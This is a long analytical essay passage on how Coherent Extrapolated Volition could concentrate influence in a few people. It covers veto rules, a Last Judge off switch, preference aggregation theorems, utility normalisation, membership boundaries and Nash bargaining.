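The group would do better on questions where nobody else has a clear view. Hardly anyone today has a preference about the order in which an AI should evaluate people's desires, so if 1 per cent of members had a firm, carefully argued position on it, they might meet no real opposition. Extrapolation should help the other members resist, because they would be better informed and see how an obscure clause would affect them. It would help least if the specialists stayed several steps ahead of everyone else. The essay doesn't specify how many supporters count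 as "many".

The bias towards blocking can also protect an advantage that a group already has. If the programmers' first version happened to include a rule that favoured some members, those members could oppose correcting it. Their opposition might be enough to keep the rule, even if they could never have won the support to introduce it.

A group might even use its objections to choose an outcome. Suppose the Moon has ten possible uses and the group strongly opposes nine of them. Ruling out any one use removes a narrow slice of the future and takes little agreement, but ruling out all nine leaves only the use the group wants. The essay doesn't specify whether the AI would consider the nine objections separately or together. Considering them together would prevent this, and other people's objections to the tenth use might too.

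If a strong win can replace the rules, a small group could gain control in another way. Suppose that in each round of rewriting, 80 per cent of the remaining members remove the other 20 per cent. About 11 per cent of humanity would still have a say after ten rounds, and only one or two people would after a hundred. A few skilled coalition-builders who were on the winning side every time could end up in charge without ever having been a majority.

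Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studied whether voting rules last when people can use them to vote in a different rule. In this model, people vote on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each person prefers the rule that will most often give them their way. A rule is self-maintaining if no proposal to replace it can pass under the rule itself.

In such a model, the group that holds power can shrink. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dora and Fred, for example, decide everything by majority vote, and each is equally likely to favour yes or no on any question, whatever the others favour. Each gets their way about 69 per cent of the time. If Ana, Ben and Chloe exclude the other two and decide by majority among themselves, each of the three gets their way 75 per cent of the time. All three therefore gain by voting to exclude Dora and Fred, and their votes are enough to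 pass the change.

Now suppose someone proposes that a yes from either Ana or Ben should be enough to pass anything. Ana and Ben would still get their way 75 per cent of the time, so they don't mind whether the rule changes. Chloe would get her way only 50 per cent of the time, so she votes against it. If Ana and Ben both vote for it, it passes two to one. Ana can then propose that she alone should decide everything, and under the new rule her own vote is enough to pass it.

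Gafni proves a general version of this result. If indifferent voters might vote for a change, dictatorship is the only self-maintaining rule in a broad class of voting rules. The class includes every rule under which extra support can't defeat a proposal and a unanimous group always gets its way.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If indifferent voters always voted to keep the existing rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe would stop at majority rule among the three of them. Almost any reasonable rule can also survive if voters share suitable beliefs about which questions will come up. The voters in the basic model are also short-sighted and care only about getting their way. Ben would be foolish to support a rule that let Ana make herself dictator, and extrapolated members ought to foresee this. Gafni considers such forward-looking voters, who may reject a tempting change because of what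 would follow it.

Once a strong win can remove the coherence rules, foresight is therefore a better defence than the rules are. Many members of the first 80 per cent would have reason to fear being in a later 20 per cent, though not those who were confident of staying in the winning group.

Knowing more could make a small ruling group easier to sustain. In an extension of the model, Gafni lets voters gain both from making correct decisions and from exploiting existing resources. The stable size of the ruling group falls as voters get better at identifying the correct decision, and as more of the gain comes from resources. Large groups are useful partly because they pool the knowledge of people who often make mistakes. If CEV made each member much better informed, it would weaken this reason for including everyone. Members would then have to include one another out of fairness or fear of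 being excluded themselves.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main protection against a terrible result is a veto. The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only 1 to approve it or 0 to reject it. He forbids the programmers to steer a running CEV but lets them switch it off before the final launch. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing about the outcome beyond the judge's verdict.

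A judge could easily reject a good future because it looked strange. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans from 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. But if no judge looks, a programming mistake that one would have noticed could destroy the world.

A judge who can use a veto repeatedly can also use it to choose an outcome. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Picking from sixteen attempts would give the judge four bits, and Yudkowsky would be extremely reluctant to go that far.

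The judge might also fail to say no when it mattered. In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg, who has written several critiques of CEV, describes how a careful team might disable the off switch. If the switch kept stopping the launch, the team might decide that it was faulty, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse.

Cederborg also considers giving the switch to an extrapolated version of a person called Steve. If the extrapolation used a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, it could produce something that understood the danger but thought it had no right to overrule a project humans had started. The real Steve wouldn't have that concern, but he wouldn't understand the danger either. Cederborg objects only to relying on a judge, not to having one.

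The judge is a weak safeguard against domination in particular. Mass torture would be easy to notice, but a pleasant future chosen by a few members might look much like one chosen by everybody. To tell them apart, the judge would have to know how much influence each member had.

### A veto for the people who built it

Arbital revisits the 80/20 case as the "selfish bastards" problem, with a larger majority. Suppose 90 per cent of people would, after any reasonable extrapolation, want a world in which they had rights but could create and hurt artificial people. The people who built or paid for the AI are in the other 10 per cent. Their strong objections don't prevent this outcome, because the majority would enjoy being god-emperors too much.

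Its answer is a check in three stages:

- The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. The contributors' CEV can accept or reject everyone's CEV but can't amend it.
- If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on this fallback.
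- If they reject the fallback as well, the AI shuts down safely and the developers think again.

The filter is meant as poetic justice, because people who would have overridden everyone else if they had the power have little basis for objecting when the builders override them.

The check is hard to reconcile with the 2004 essay, where Yudkowsky wrote that anyone tampering with CEV to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it. He could reply that the contributors only accept or reject a result, as a Last Judge would. But their veto triggers the filter, which changes whose wishes count.

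Its rule for who gets a veto also favours capable people. The contributors would mostly be people with the money, technical skill or connections to help build a superintelligence. Suppose a funder made 40 per cent of the contribution, two lead scientists made 20 per cent each, and 200 other people shared the remaining 20 per cent equally. If influence within the group followed these weights, the effective number of contributors would be about four.

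Two-chamber legislatures have a milder version of this imbalance. *Power index rankings in bicameral legislatures and the US legislative system* (2017) ranks lawmakers by how much power the voting rules give them. A senator, one of 100, ranks above a representative, one of 435, whether the Senate needs 51 votes to pass a bill or all 100. CEV's contributors would be like members of a chamber far smaller than the rest of humanity's, and they would also have seats in the larger one.

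Arbital proposes two precautions to stop the contributors from exploiting their veto. The AI would extrapolate everyone as though nobody worried about the veto, so that people didn't shape their wishes to please the contributors. It would also remove any thought among the contributors that they might do better by rejecting the result and waiting for the next option, so that they judged only whether the result was too horrible to allow. These precautions would stop the contributors from threatening a veto to bargain for a larger share, if the AI could cleanly separate strategy from sincere judgement.

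Even then, the contributors' values would determine what counts as too horrible. The filter that removes uncaring decision-making from the fallback doesn't apply to the contributors' own CEV, so a selfish group of contributors could reject a result that nearly everyone else would welcome. They couldn't directly replace it with their own wishes, but if they rejected the fallback too, the project would go back to its developers, and some of the same people would probably help write the next version.

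## Adding preferences together: scales, weights and who is counted

Yudkowsky wanted a strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity to be able to counter a weak one held by 60 per cent. To apply that rule, the AI must compare how strongly different people want things. Economists have studied such comparisons since the mid-twentieth century. They know a good deal about the form a group's preferences should take, but much less about how much weight each person should get.

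### What rankings alone can't do

Suppose the AI knows only the order in which people rank their options. Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide whether a valley becomes forest, farmland or a reservoir. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben puts farmland first, then the reservoir, then forest. Chloe puts the reservoir first, then forest, then farmland. Two of the three prefer forest to farmland, two prefer farmland to the reservoir, and two prefer the reservoir to forest, so whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

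Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's.

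The dictator in Arrow's theorem could be any member, from the least capable to the most capable. The theorem does not imply that anyone will take over, and real voting systems usually give up one of its other conditions instead of having a dictator.

An AI that could read people's minds would know more than their rankings. It might know that Ana barely cares about the valley and that Chloe cares a great deal. But Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds if each person's strength of preference is measured on a scale that can't be compared with anyone else's. The AI needs to be able to tell that Chloe cares more than Ana does.

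### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955, John Harsanyi started instead from preferences about gambles, which can be used to put numbers on one person's wishes. If Ana is indifferent between farmland for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of forest and a 30 per cent chance of the reservoir, then farmland is seven tenths of the way up her scale from the reservoir to forest. Economists call such a number a utility.

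Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences about gambles are consistent enough to give such numbers, and that the group's are too. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out the conditions for this consistency. One is independence, which means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. The remaining premise is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall.

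From these premises, Harsanyi derived that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first member's utility, w₁ is that member's weight, and so on.

The group's utility has to be a sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben are a group and multiply their utilities instead. One outcome gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1. Both products are zero, so a coin toss between these outcomes is worth zero to the group. A third outcome gives each of them 0.5 for certain. Its product is 0.25, so the group prefers it to the coin toss. But Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the coin toss too, so neither minds which they get. The group would have a preference that none of its members shared, which breaks the premise connecting its preferences to theirs. Adding avoids this because the total the group expects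 is always the sum of what its members expect.

Suppose Ana and Ben both need a kidney, there is only one, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. The independence axiom then requires the group to be indifferent between giving it to Ana and tossing a coin. Many people dislike this, because a coin toss seems fairer. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends adding up utilities against such complaints. It argues that people's intuitions about sharing out goods are a poor guide to sharing out utility, and that anyone who wants to add a term for equality should give up that term before giving up the axioms. This is persuasive about wealth, since a second house usually adds less to someone's utility than a first, but less persuasive about the kidney, where the complaint is that Ben gets no fair chance.

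The theorem fits CEV well in one respect, since it applies most cleanly when everyone agrees on the probabilities, and members would agree on them if the AI replaced their beliefs with its own. It fits poorly in others. The theorem requires consistent utilities, which a muddled volition doesn't yield. The 2004 coherence rules also let the AI hold back when wishes conflict, whereas a weighted sum nearly always favours one option, even if only slightly.

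The theorem doesn't supply the weights, which is what matters most for domination. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which works out how agents in distant parts of the universe could agree on a shared goal, Oesterheld points out that the theorem even allows someone to give positive weight only to their own utility. A slightly stronger premise, that the group must prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, rules out weights of zero. It would still allow Ana a weight of 0.999999, with everyone else sharing the rest.

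Harsanyi himself favoured equal weights. He thought people would give everyone's utility the same weight if they had to choose without knowing which member of the group they would be. This is a good reason for equality, but the AI would still need a way to determine what counts as equal.

### Putting people on one scale

Utilities, like temperatures, can be measured in units of any size. If a set of numbers describes Ana's preferences, the same numbers multiplied by 100 describe them just as well, because she would make the same choices. But once the AI adds her numbers to Ben's, multiplying hers by 100 makes her count a hundred times as much. As Oesterheld observes, anyone who adds up utilities without weights is still choosing weights by choosing the units.

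Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection, that numbers taken from choices among gambles might not measure how well people's lives go. Greaves defends Harsanyi against it in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Although CEV still needs units for measuring preferences, the objection applies less to it because it is meant to combine what people would want, which may include things unrelated to their own welfare.

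The simplest remedy is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed that a weakened version of Arrow's conditions, applied to gambles, leads only to this rule.

It can still treat people unequally. Oesterheld imagines one party who cares mainly about a state of affairs that is rarely attainable, and another who divides the world into good and bad states that come up all the time. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 equally likely outcomes. Fred rates one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, while Dora rates 50 at 1 and the rest at 0. In a choice between two outcomes picked at random, Dora has a stake about half the time and Fred only 2 per cent of the time. When Fred's favourite is up against an outcome Dora prefers, his 1 only ties with hers. Fred might reasonably feel that he had gained little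 from taking part.

Variance normalisation tries to correct this by giving everyone's utilities the same variance, rather than the same distance between best and worst. Variance measures how widely numbers are scattered around their average. Fred's utilities hardly vary, so the method stretches them a lot. The gap between his favourite and everything else becomes about 10, while Dora's gap between good and bad becomes 2. Fred still seldom has anything at stake, but when he does, he now gets his way.

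Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for variance normalisation, partly as a way to weigh rival moral theories against one another. Oesterheld reports Cotton-Barratt's result that, under certain assumptions, it is the only scaling that gives every party equal voting power. Equal voting power is close to what equal influence means for CEV, so variance normalisation looks like the better starting point.

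Its weakness is that the variance depends on which outcomes the AI considers and how likely it thinks they are. Suppose the AI lists 900 more outcomes, all equally likely, and Fred cares about none of them, while Dora again thinks half of them are good. His gap rises from about 10 to about 32 and hers stays at 2, although neither has changed their mind about anything. Range normalisation is less sensitive to the number of outcomes listed, but a single new outcome can change someone's whole scale if it is worse or better for them than all the others. It also cannot be used for a person whose utilities have no upper or lower limit.

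The AI might choose the list of outcomes sensibly, but the programmers would first have to tell it what counts as sensible.

### Strong feelings as a source of power

Suppose, in the earlier example, that 60 people want to end ageing, each with a preference of strength 1, and 10 want it to continue, each with strength 10. The totals are 60 for ending it and 100 for continuing, so the 10 win. If influence is proportional to strength, the effective number of members in this group of 70 is only about 24.

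The 10 people in this example have stronger wishes than the 60 on the scale the AI is using, but they needn't be more capable. They needn't know more, reason better or have any friends. In the extreme case, which Robert Nozick called a utility monster, one person's feelings are so intense that they outweigh everyone else's. If eight billion people each had a strength of 1, one more person with a strength of eight billion would have half of the total weight.

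Range normalisation prevents this. With only two options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so 60 against 100 becomes 60 against 10, a head count. Variance normalisation has the same effect. Here both methods remove strength of feeling, and with it Yudkowsky's reason for letting a determined minority resist a lukewarm majority.

Some of it returns once there are more than two options. Suppose the AI also considers a terrible plague that nobody wants. The 60 people who support ending ageing now put the plague at 0 and ending ageing at 1. They think continued ageing is far closer to ending ageing than to the plague, so they put it at 0.9. The 10 opponents consider ending ageing just as bad as the plague, so they put both at 0 and continued ageing at 1. Ending ageing gets 60 points. Continued ageing gets 54 from the 60 supporters of ending ageing and 10 from the 10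 opponents, so it wins with 64.

Those 10 people won because they thought nothing was worse than the end of ageing. If they had thought the plague much worse, as most people would, they might have put the end of ageing at 0.9, and it would then have won by 69 to 64.

Range normalisation therefore stops a utility monster from dominating, but it favours fanatics, who have their whole range at stake on one question. If 10 per cent of humanity were fanatics about a question, and the other 90 per cent had only a tenth of their range at stake on it, the 10 per cent would win by 800 million points to 720 million. The effective number of members wouldn't reveal this, because the winning group is so large.

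Extrapolation might calm some of these people. The AI would leave out hatred that a person disowned, and better information would remove fears based on mistakes. But some people would presumably still put one cause above everything else however long they reflected, and the 2004 essay gives extra weight to a settled philosophy. An AI that reads minds can at least avoid the most common problem with asking people how much they care, which is that they exaggerate.

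### Weights for being right

Most people who want to give some members more weight have better judgement in mind, and would be appalled to see anyone rewarded for fanaticism. For questions with a right answer, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much extra weight good judgement deserves. Suppose a group must choose between two answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and each member is right with a known probability p. The group will be right most often if each member's vote has the weight

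w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982.

The formula comes from combining evidence. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of whatever she says, and a member who is right 60 per cent of the time gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If the members' errors are independent, the odds multiply, so five such members who agree give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. This is less than 9 to 1, so the group should believe the expert even if all five disagree with her. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the expert a weight of 2.20 and the other five a combined weight of 2.03.

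The best rule for this group of six is therefore a dictatorship. Following the expert gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while an equal vote, with ties decided by a coin, gives it about 77 per cent of the time. If a sixth ordinary member joined, the others could overrule the expert, but only unanimously. She would still have about 84 per cent of the influence, measured by how often each member's vote would decide the result if everyone voted yes or no at random. The effective number of members would be about 1.4 out of seven.

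Under the formula, domination is much harder in a large group. Someone who is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a weight of 6.9, equal to the combined weight of only 17 people who are right 60 per cent of the time. In a population of eight billion, no individual could come close to deciding the result through accuracy alone, provided everyone else was a little better than chance and their errors were independent.

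That is a large proviso, because people share teachers, languages and religions. If a million people all took their opinion from the same newspaper, and the newspaper was right 60 per cent of the time, they would provide no more evidence than one reader, so a single expert who is right 90 per cent of the time should outweigh them all. CEV would also link people by having the same AI extrapolate everyone. If the AI made the same mistake about each of them, a million agreeing volitions would provide very little evidence.

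The formula also requires a correct answer, so it works for questions such as whether a drug is safe. When Ana wants a forest and Chloe wants a reservoir, there may be no correct answer, and then p has no meaning. Even if moral questions do have correct answers, someone would have to know many of them already to measure anybody's accuracy. Members would probably score well by agreeing with whoever wrote the test.

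The formula gives no weight to a member who is right half of the time. It gives a negative weight to a member who is right 40 per cent of the time, which means that the group should count his vote for the other side. Few people would accept this rule for citizens, even though it is a sensible way to use readings from a faulty thermometer.

### Nobel laureates, or everyone

A LessWrong post proposed a selective extrapolation base, in which the AI would start with a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel laureates other than peace prize winners. Its author argued that reading billions of minds might be impractical, and that a small group with similar outlooks would more easily produce a coherent result. He also expected laureates to be more likely than people in general to turn out kind. He thought excluding everyone else was a trivial wrong compared with the joy and suffering at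 stake, especially since the group might later choose to include them.

Commenters objected that great science is poor evidence of good character, that CEV is already supposed to make people smarter, and that a group of similar people with large egos might go wrong together. The plan's author also worried that the group might fall under the influence of a single person. Even if that didn't happen, and 300 laureates had equal shares, the effective number of members would be 300 out of eight billion.

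One commenter suggested choosing people by lottery, which would be a better answer to the practical problem. A random sample of 10,000 would usually estimate the support for any view to within one percentage point. Everyone would have the same chance of selection, and so the same expected influence. Although the sample would probably miss a view held by one person in a million, it would include views held by half the world, which the laureates could easily miss.

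In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky rejected weighting people by wisdom and kindness because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He also thought the AI would still have to consult everyone, since it would need to learn from the extrapolated majority what wisdom and kindness are. He thought it would be foolish to ask those who consider themselves wise, and that programmers who supplied their own criteria for choosing leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. His strongest argument is that if humanity's best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone.

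Under the jury formula, if one member is right 60 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, the second deserves 5.4 times the weight of the first. If extrapolation raises them to 99 and 99.9 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5. If it brings them to the same level, they deserve equal weights.

The person who made the selective proposal had read Yudkowsky's answer and wasn't satisfied by it. He accepted that anyone might end up wanting the same things as the laureates after a perfect extrapolation, but he wanted a safeguard in case the extrapolation was imperfect. He and Yudkowsky really do disagree about how much extrapolation can achieve. But his safeguard depends on choosing the right people beforehand, using the unimproved judgement that CEV is meant to correct. It would also give rival projects a reason to fight over who is on the list.

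### Ranking values instead of people

It might be possible to give wisdom more weight without deciding who is wise. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a method that compares values with one another without grading the people who hold them. They wanted a target for training language models, and their participants were 500 Americans chosen to match the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation.

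Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer behave. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. GPT-4, a language model, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer.

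To get past slogans such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer asked participants about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to at the time. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when making a choice of this kind. One card might have the chatbot look for more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, and the whole process took the median participant 15 minutes.

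GPT-4 next wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, which gives a value a higher score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values.

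PageRank lets one judgement build on another. Suppose people think that value A is wiser than each of five other values, and that value D is wiser than A. With PageRank's usual settings, if each of the five has a score of 1, A gets 5.25 and D gets 5.46. D ranks highest even though nobody has compared it with any of the five. A good idea that occurs to only a few people can therefore rank first.

There is some evidence that the method found expertise. The researchers identified 60 interviews in which participants said that they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts. This is only one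 value on one question, though, so it doesn't establish that the method reliably finds expertise.

The researchers showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their own value's position was fair. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The graph contained only one small cycle, like the one in Ana, Ben and Chloe's choice about the valley. The researchers ignored the arrows in it, and in about 4 per cent of cases they left a conflict unresolved.

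The method answers one of Yudkowsky's objections to merit weights, because every participant can propose a value and judge other people's. It could still concentrate influence in two ways. First, the winner can depend on a single arrow, as in the example with A and D. Second, few people judge each arrow. Five hundred people reading three stories each make 1,500 judgements. If those judgements covered at least the 100 comparisons that became arrows, each comparison had 15 judges or fewer on average. The people who happened to judge an arrow near the top would have far more effect on the result than the rest.

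GPT-4's influence is the more serious concern. It conducted the interviews, proposed which values might improve on which, and wrote stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. If GPT-4's stories favoured certain values, participants might vote those values to the top and sincerely consider the result fair. The researchers claim some protection against people who repeat slogans in good faith, but leave deliberate manipulation for later work.

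The researchers present their moral graph as an alternative to CEV. In their view, CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must guess, while anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace a winning value back to the people who proposed it. This makes domination considerably easier to detect. However, the graph records only what people can recognise as wiser today, and the researchers had not trained a model on it when they published. They hope that a superintelligence could add arrows for humans to check, which would make the quality of its storytelling matter even more.

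### Who counts as a member

Before an AI can weight anyone's preferences, its designers have to decide whose to include. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, calls this the problem of standing. He distinguishes it from measurement (how to find out what those included want) and aggregation (how to combine the results). He argues that designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because it can't consult anyone until they are made.

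Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of humans now alive and letting them decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees, when they rewrite the procedure. Tomasik, in *CEV*, objects that it is arbitrary to leave out animals, the dead, and people who might have been born but weren't. Wherever the designers draw the line, they put their own values into the result. Tomasik cares especially about the suffering of wild animals, and any animals left out depend entirely on whether those included happen to care about them.

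Even if the designers included chimpanzees or six-month-old babies, the AI might find no wishes in them that it could extrapolate to a view about the future, in which case they would have hardly any influence. One commenter on Tomasik's essay replied that leaving some parts of CEV unspecified doesn't make its result completely arbitrary. The commenter admitted that some of the value systems CEV could produce were abhorrent, but thought them better as a class than any other class of value systems. Tomasik has since become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV as a form of compromise, but his point about the boundary still seems right.

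Giving every member an equal vote also gives people a reason to make more members. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, told a story in which Dr. Evil learns that a rival project will run CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can copy his mind onto a computer but has room for only a few hundred full copies. So he makes a trillion nearly identical ones, which compress into little more space than one, and gives each a slightly different experience so that it will count as a separate person. The rest of humanity then has less than 1 per cent of the weight.

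The effective number of members in this case depends on whether Dr. Evil's copies count separately. If they do, there are about a trillion members with equal shares, and influence looks very widespread. If all the copies count as one person, Dr. Evil has 99.2 per cent of the influence and the effective number is 1.02. The formula can't determine which count is correct, because someone has to decide what a person is before using it.

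Readers suggested many repairs, and most of them have awkward side effects:

- Treat very similar minds as one. This would deal with Dr. Evil, but it would also shrink any real majority whose members thought alike. If 60 people agreed closely and 10 others all had different views, the 60 would count once and the 10 would count ten times.
- Weight minds by how much computing time they are going to use. Slow copies would get little, but anyone who could afford faster computers would get more.
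- Include every possible human mind, so that copying adds nothing. The designers would then have to define "human" precisely enough to pick out minds that have never existed, and their definition could decide the result.
- Let the members who existed before the copying began decide what to do about it. They would have every reason to give the copies less weight or to forbid copying altogether.

The last of these is the most promising, but it needs a cut-off date, and Wei Dai asked what would make one date fairer than another. Some groups had larger families than others over the past century, so counting today's population instead of that of 1900 gives their descendants more votes. Tomasik makes the same point about Catholics, whose numbers partly reflect their church's teaching on birth control. People don't generally think of these families as cheating, and it's hard to say exactly how Dr.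 Evil differs from them, except that he increases his numbers quickly and in order to win.

Another reader pointed out that Dr. Evil could also exploit a head count by killing everyone who disagreed with him. Fixing the base at an earlier date would help here too, if the AI had enough information to extrapolate his victims after their deaths. The designers would therefore have to record people's minds, or at least a good deal about them, before anyone had a reason to start killing.

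## Bargaining, outside options and the power to threaten

To add up the members' preferences, the AI has to measure them on a common scale. It could avoid this by working out what the members would agree to in a negotiation. But it would then have to decide what each member gets if the negotiation fails, and that choice can put a small group in charge.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such negotiations in 1950. With two parties, it picks the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

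(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ is what the agreement is worth to the first party and d₁ is what that party gets without one. The two d's together are the disagreement point, and each is that party's fallback.

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide one unit of wealth, and each cares only about their own share. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the product of their gains over having no agreement is largest when each takes half. Now suppose Ana could secure 0.4 on her own and Ben could secure nothing. If Ana's share is x, the product is (x − 0.4)(1 − x). It is 0.08 when she takes 0.6, 0.09 when she takes 0.7, and 0.08 when she takes 0.8. So Ana gets 0.7 and Ben gets 0.3.

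The rule first gives both members their fallback and then splits the rest equally, so each gains 0.3 by agreeing. If each controls their own share, the effective number of members is about 1.7 instead of two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) write in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position.

The rule needs no common scale. If Ana multiplied all her numbers by 100, every product would be 100 times as large and the same agreement would still win. Intense feelings alone therefore give no one an advantage.

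The Nash rule can also take account of how many people are on each side. The AI would raise each side's gain to the power of that side's share of the population before multiplying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two sides. Suppose 75 per cent of people are on the first side, and both fallbacks are worth zero. Using a weighted sum, the AI would choose the first option, which scores 0.75 against 0.7 for the compromise, and the minority would get nothing. Using the Nash rule, it would choose a gamble with a five-in-six chance of the compromise and a one-in-six chance of the first option, which has an expected value of 0.58 for the minority.

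Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right, so the parties to the bargaining are moral theories. They point out that nothing determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. CEV's designers would have a similar choice, because the negotiation would take place only inside the AI's predictions.

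### If the fallback is the real world

The most obvious fallback is whatever would happen if nobody ran CEV. That would favour people who have power now.

Suppose 1,000 people in governments and AI companies could secure 40 per cent of the future for themselves, and nobody else could secure anything. If all eight billion people bargained under the Nash rule, the 1,000 would keep their 40 per cent and everyone would get an equal share of the remainder. The effective number of members would be about 6,250.

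This advantage might shrink if agreement made the world much richer. If the 40 per cent was a share of today's wealth, and CEV multiplied the total a thousandfold, it would be 0.04 per cent of the new total. But powerful people's alternative to agreement might be to build a superintelligence for themselves, and that alternative would grow in value too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes two evenly matched sides who each value winning at 100 and losing at 0. Each expects 50 from a fight, so neither should accept a compromise worth less than that. If one side had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would hold out for at least 80.

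A dangerous fight weakens the stronger side's bargaining position. Suppose Ana's fallback of 0.4 is a 40 per cent chance of winning a race to build the machine. If the race also had an even chance of killing everyone before anybody won, her fallback would fall to 0.2, and her share of the bargain would fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that treating CEV as a bargain would drastically overrepresent heads of state and AI company employees. He knew of no real bargain that had ended with everyone in the world counting equally. He thought a few powerful people would probably negotiate an ad hoc division instead.

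His main opponent replied that "each living human gets one vote" is the simplest arrangement for people to settle on. Complicated details would give everyone a reason to fight over them, and he thought humanity could lose its future in that fight. He also expected people to want to check the AI's instructions, which would favour a simple rule. A third participant doubted that the history of democracy was very reassuring. He thought governments came to include ordinary people largely because their work was valuable, and that it might not stay valuable.

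A commenter on Arbital's CEV page had made a similar objection. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, but Carol, who is rich, wants weights that follow people's present influence. The commenter argued that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal weights would reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

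The commenter compared this to suddenly becoming dictator of the world. A well-meaning dictator could share out all resources equally or leave them where they were, and people would have fair objections to both. Growth in resources would settle the argument for people who just want happy lives, but not for those who care about what happens in the rest of the world, because their wishes would compete for the same resources however plentiful they were.

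The reply cited parts of the page that defend counting every living person. Some of this defence is about power, since living people can withdraw their support or get angry, whereas animals and the dead can't. Carol would have a strong case if power were the only reason for including people, but the page also includes young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because ignoring them would be unkind.

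Equal weights are a plausible bargain when nobody could do better alone. Ana, whose fallback is 0.4, would still accept half. But an equal share among eight billion people is far less than a president could secure alone, so a president would accept it only if agreement made the total vastly larger or if failing to agree would probably be disastrous. The case for campaigning for equal weights is stronger than the case for expecting them.

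### A parliament of delegates

A different fallback could keep present power out of the bargain. One version of CEV uses a parliament that Bostrom (2009) devised in *Moral uncertainty* for a single person who is unsure about ethics. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Someone who gave egoism a 90 per cent chance of being right and utilitarianism 10 per cent might live mostly for himself but donate part of his income to research on preventing human extinction. The utilitarian delegates would give way on everything else to secure that donation.

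In an ordinary vote, a bare majority could ignore everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates in his parliament bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Newberry and Ord worked this out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In their example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to the view that pigs matter but clams don't, 10 per cent to the view that all animals matter, and 20 per cent to a rule against eating pork.

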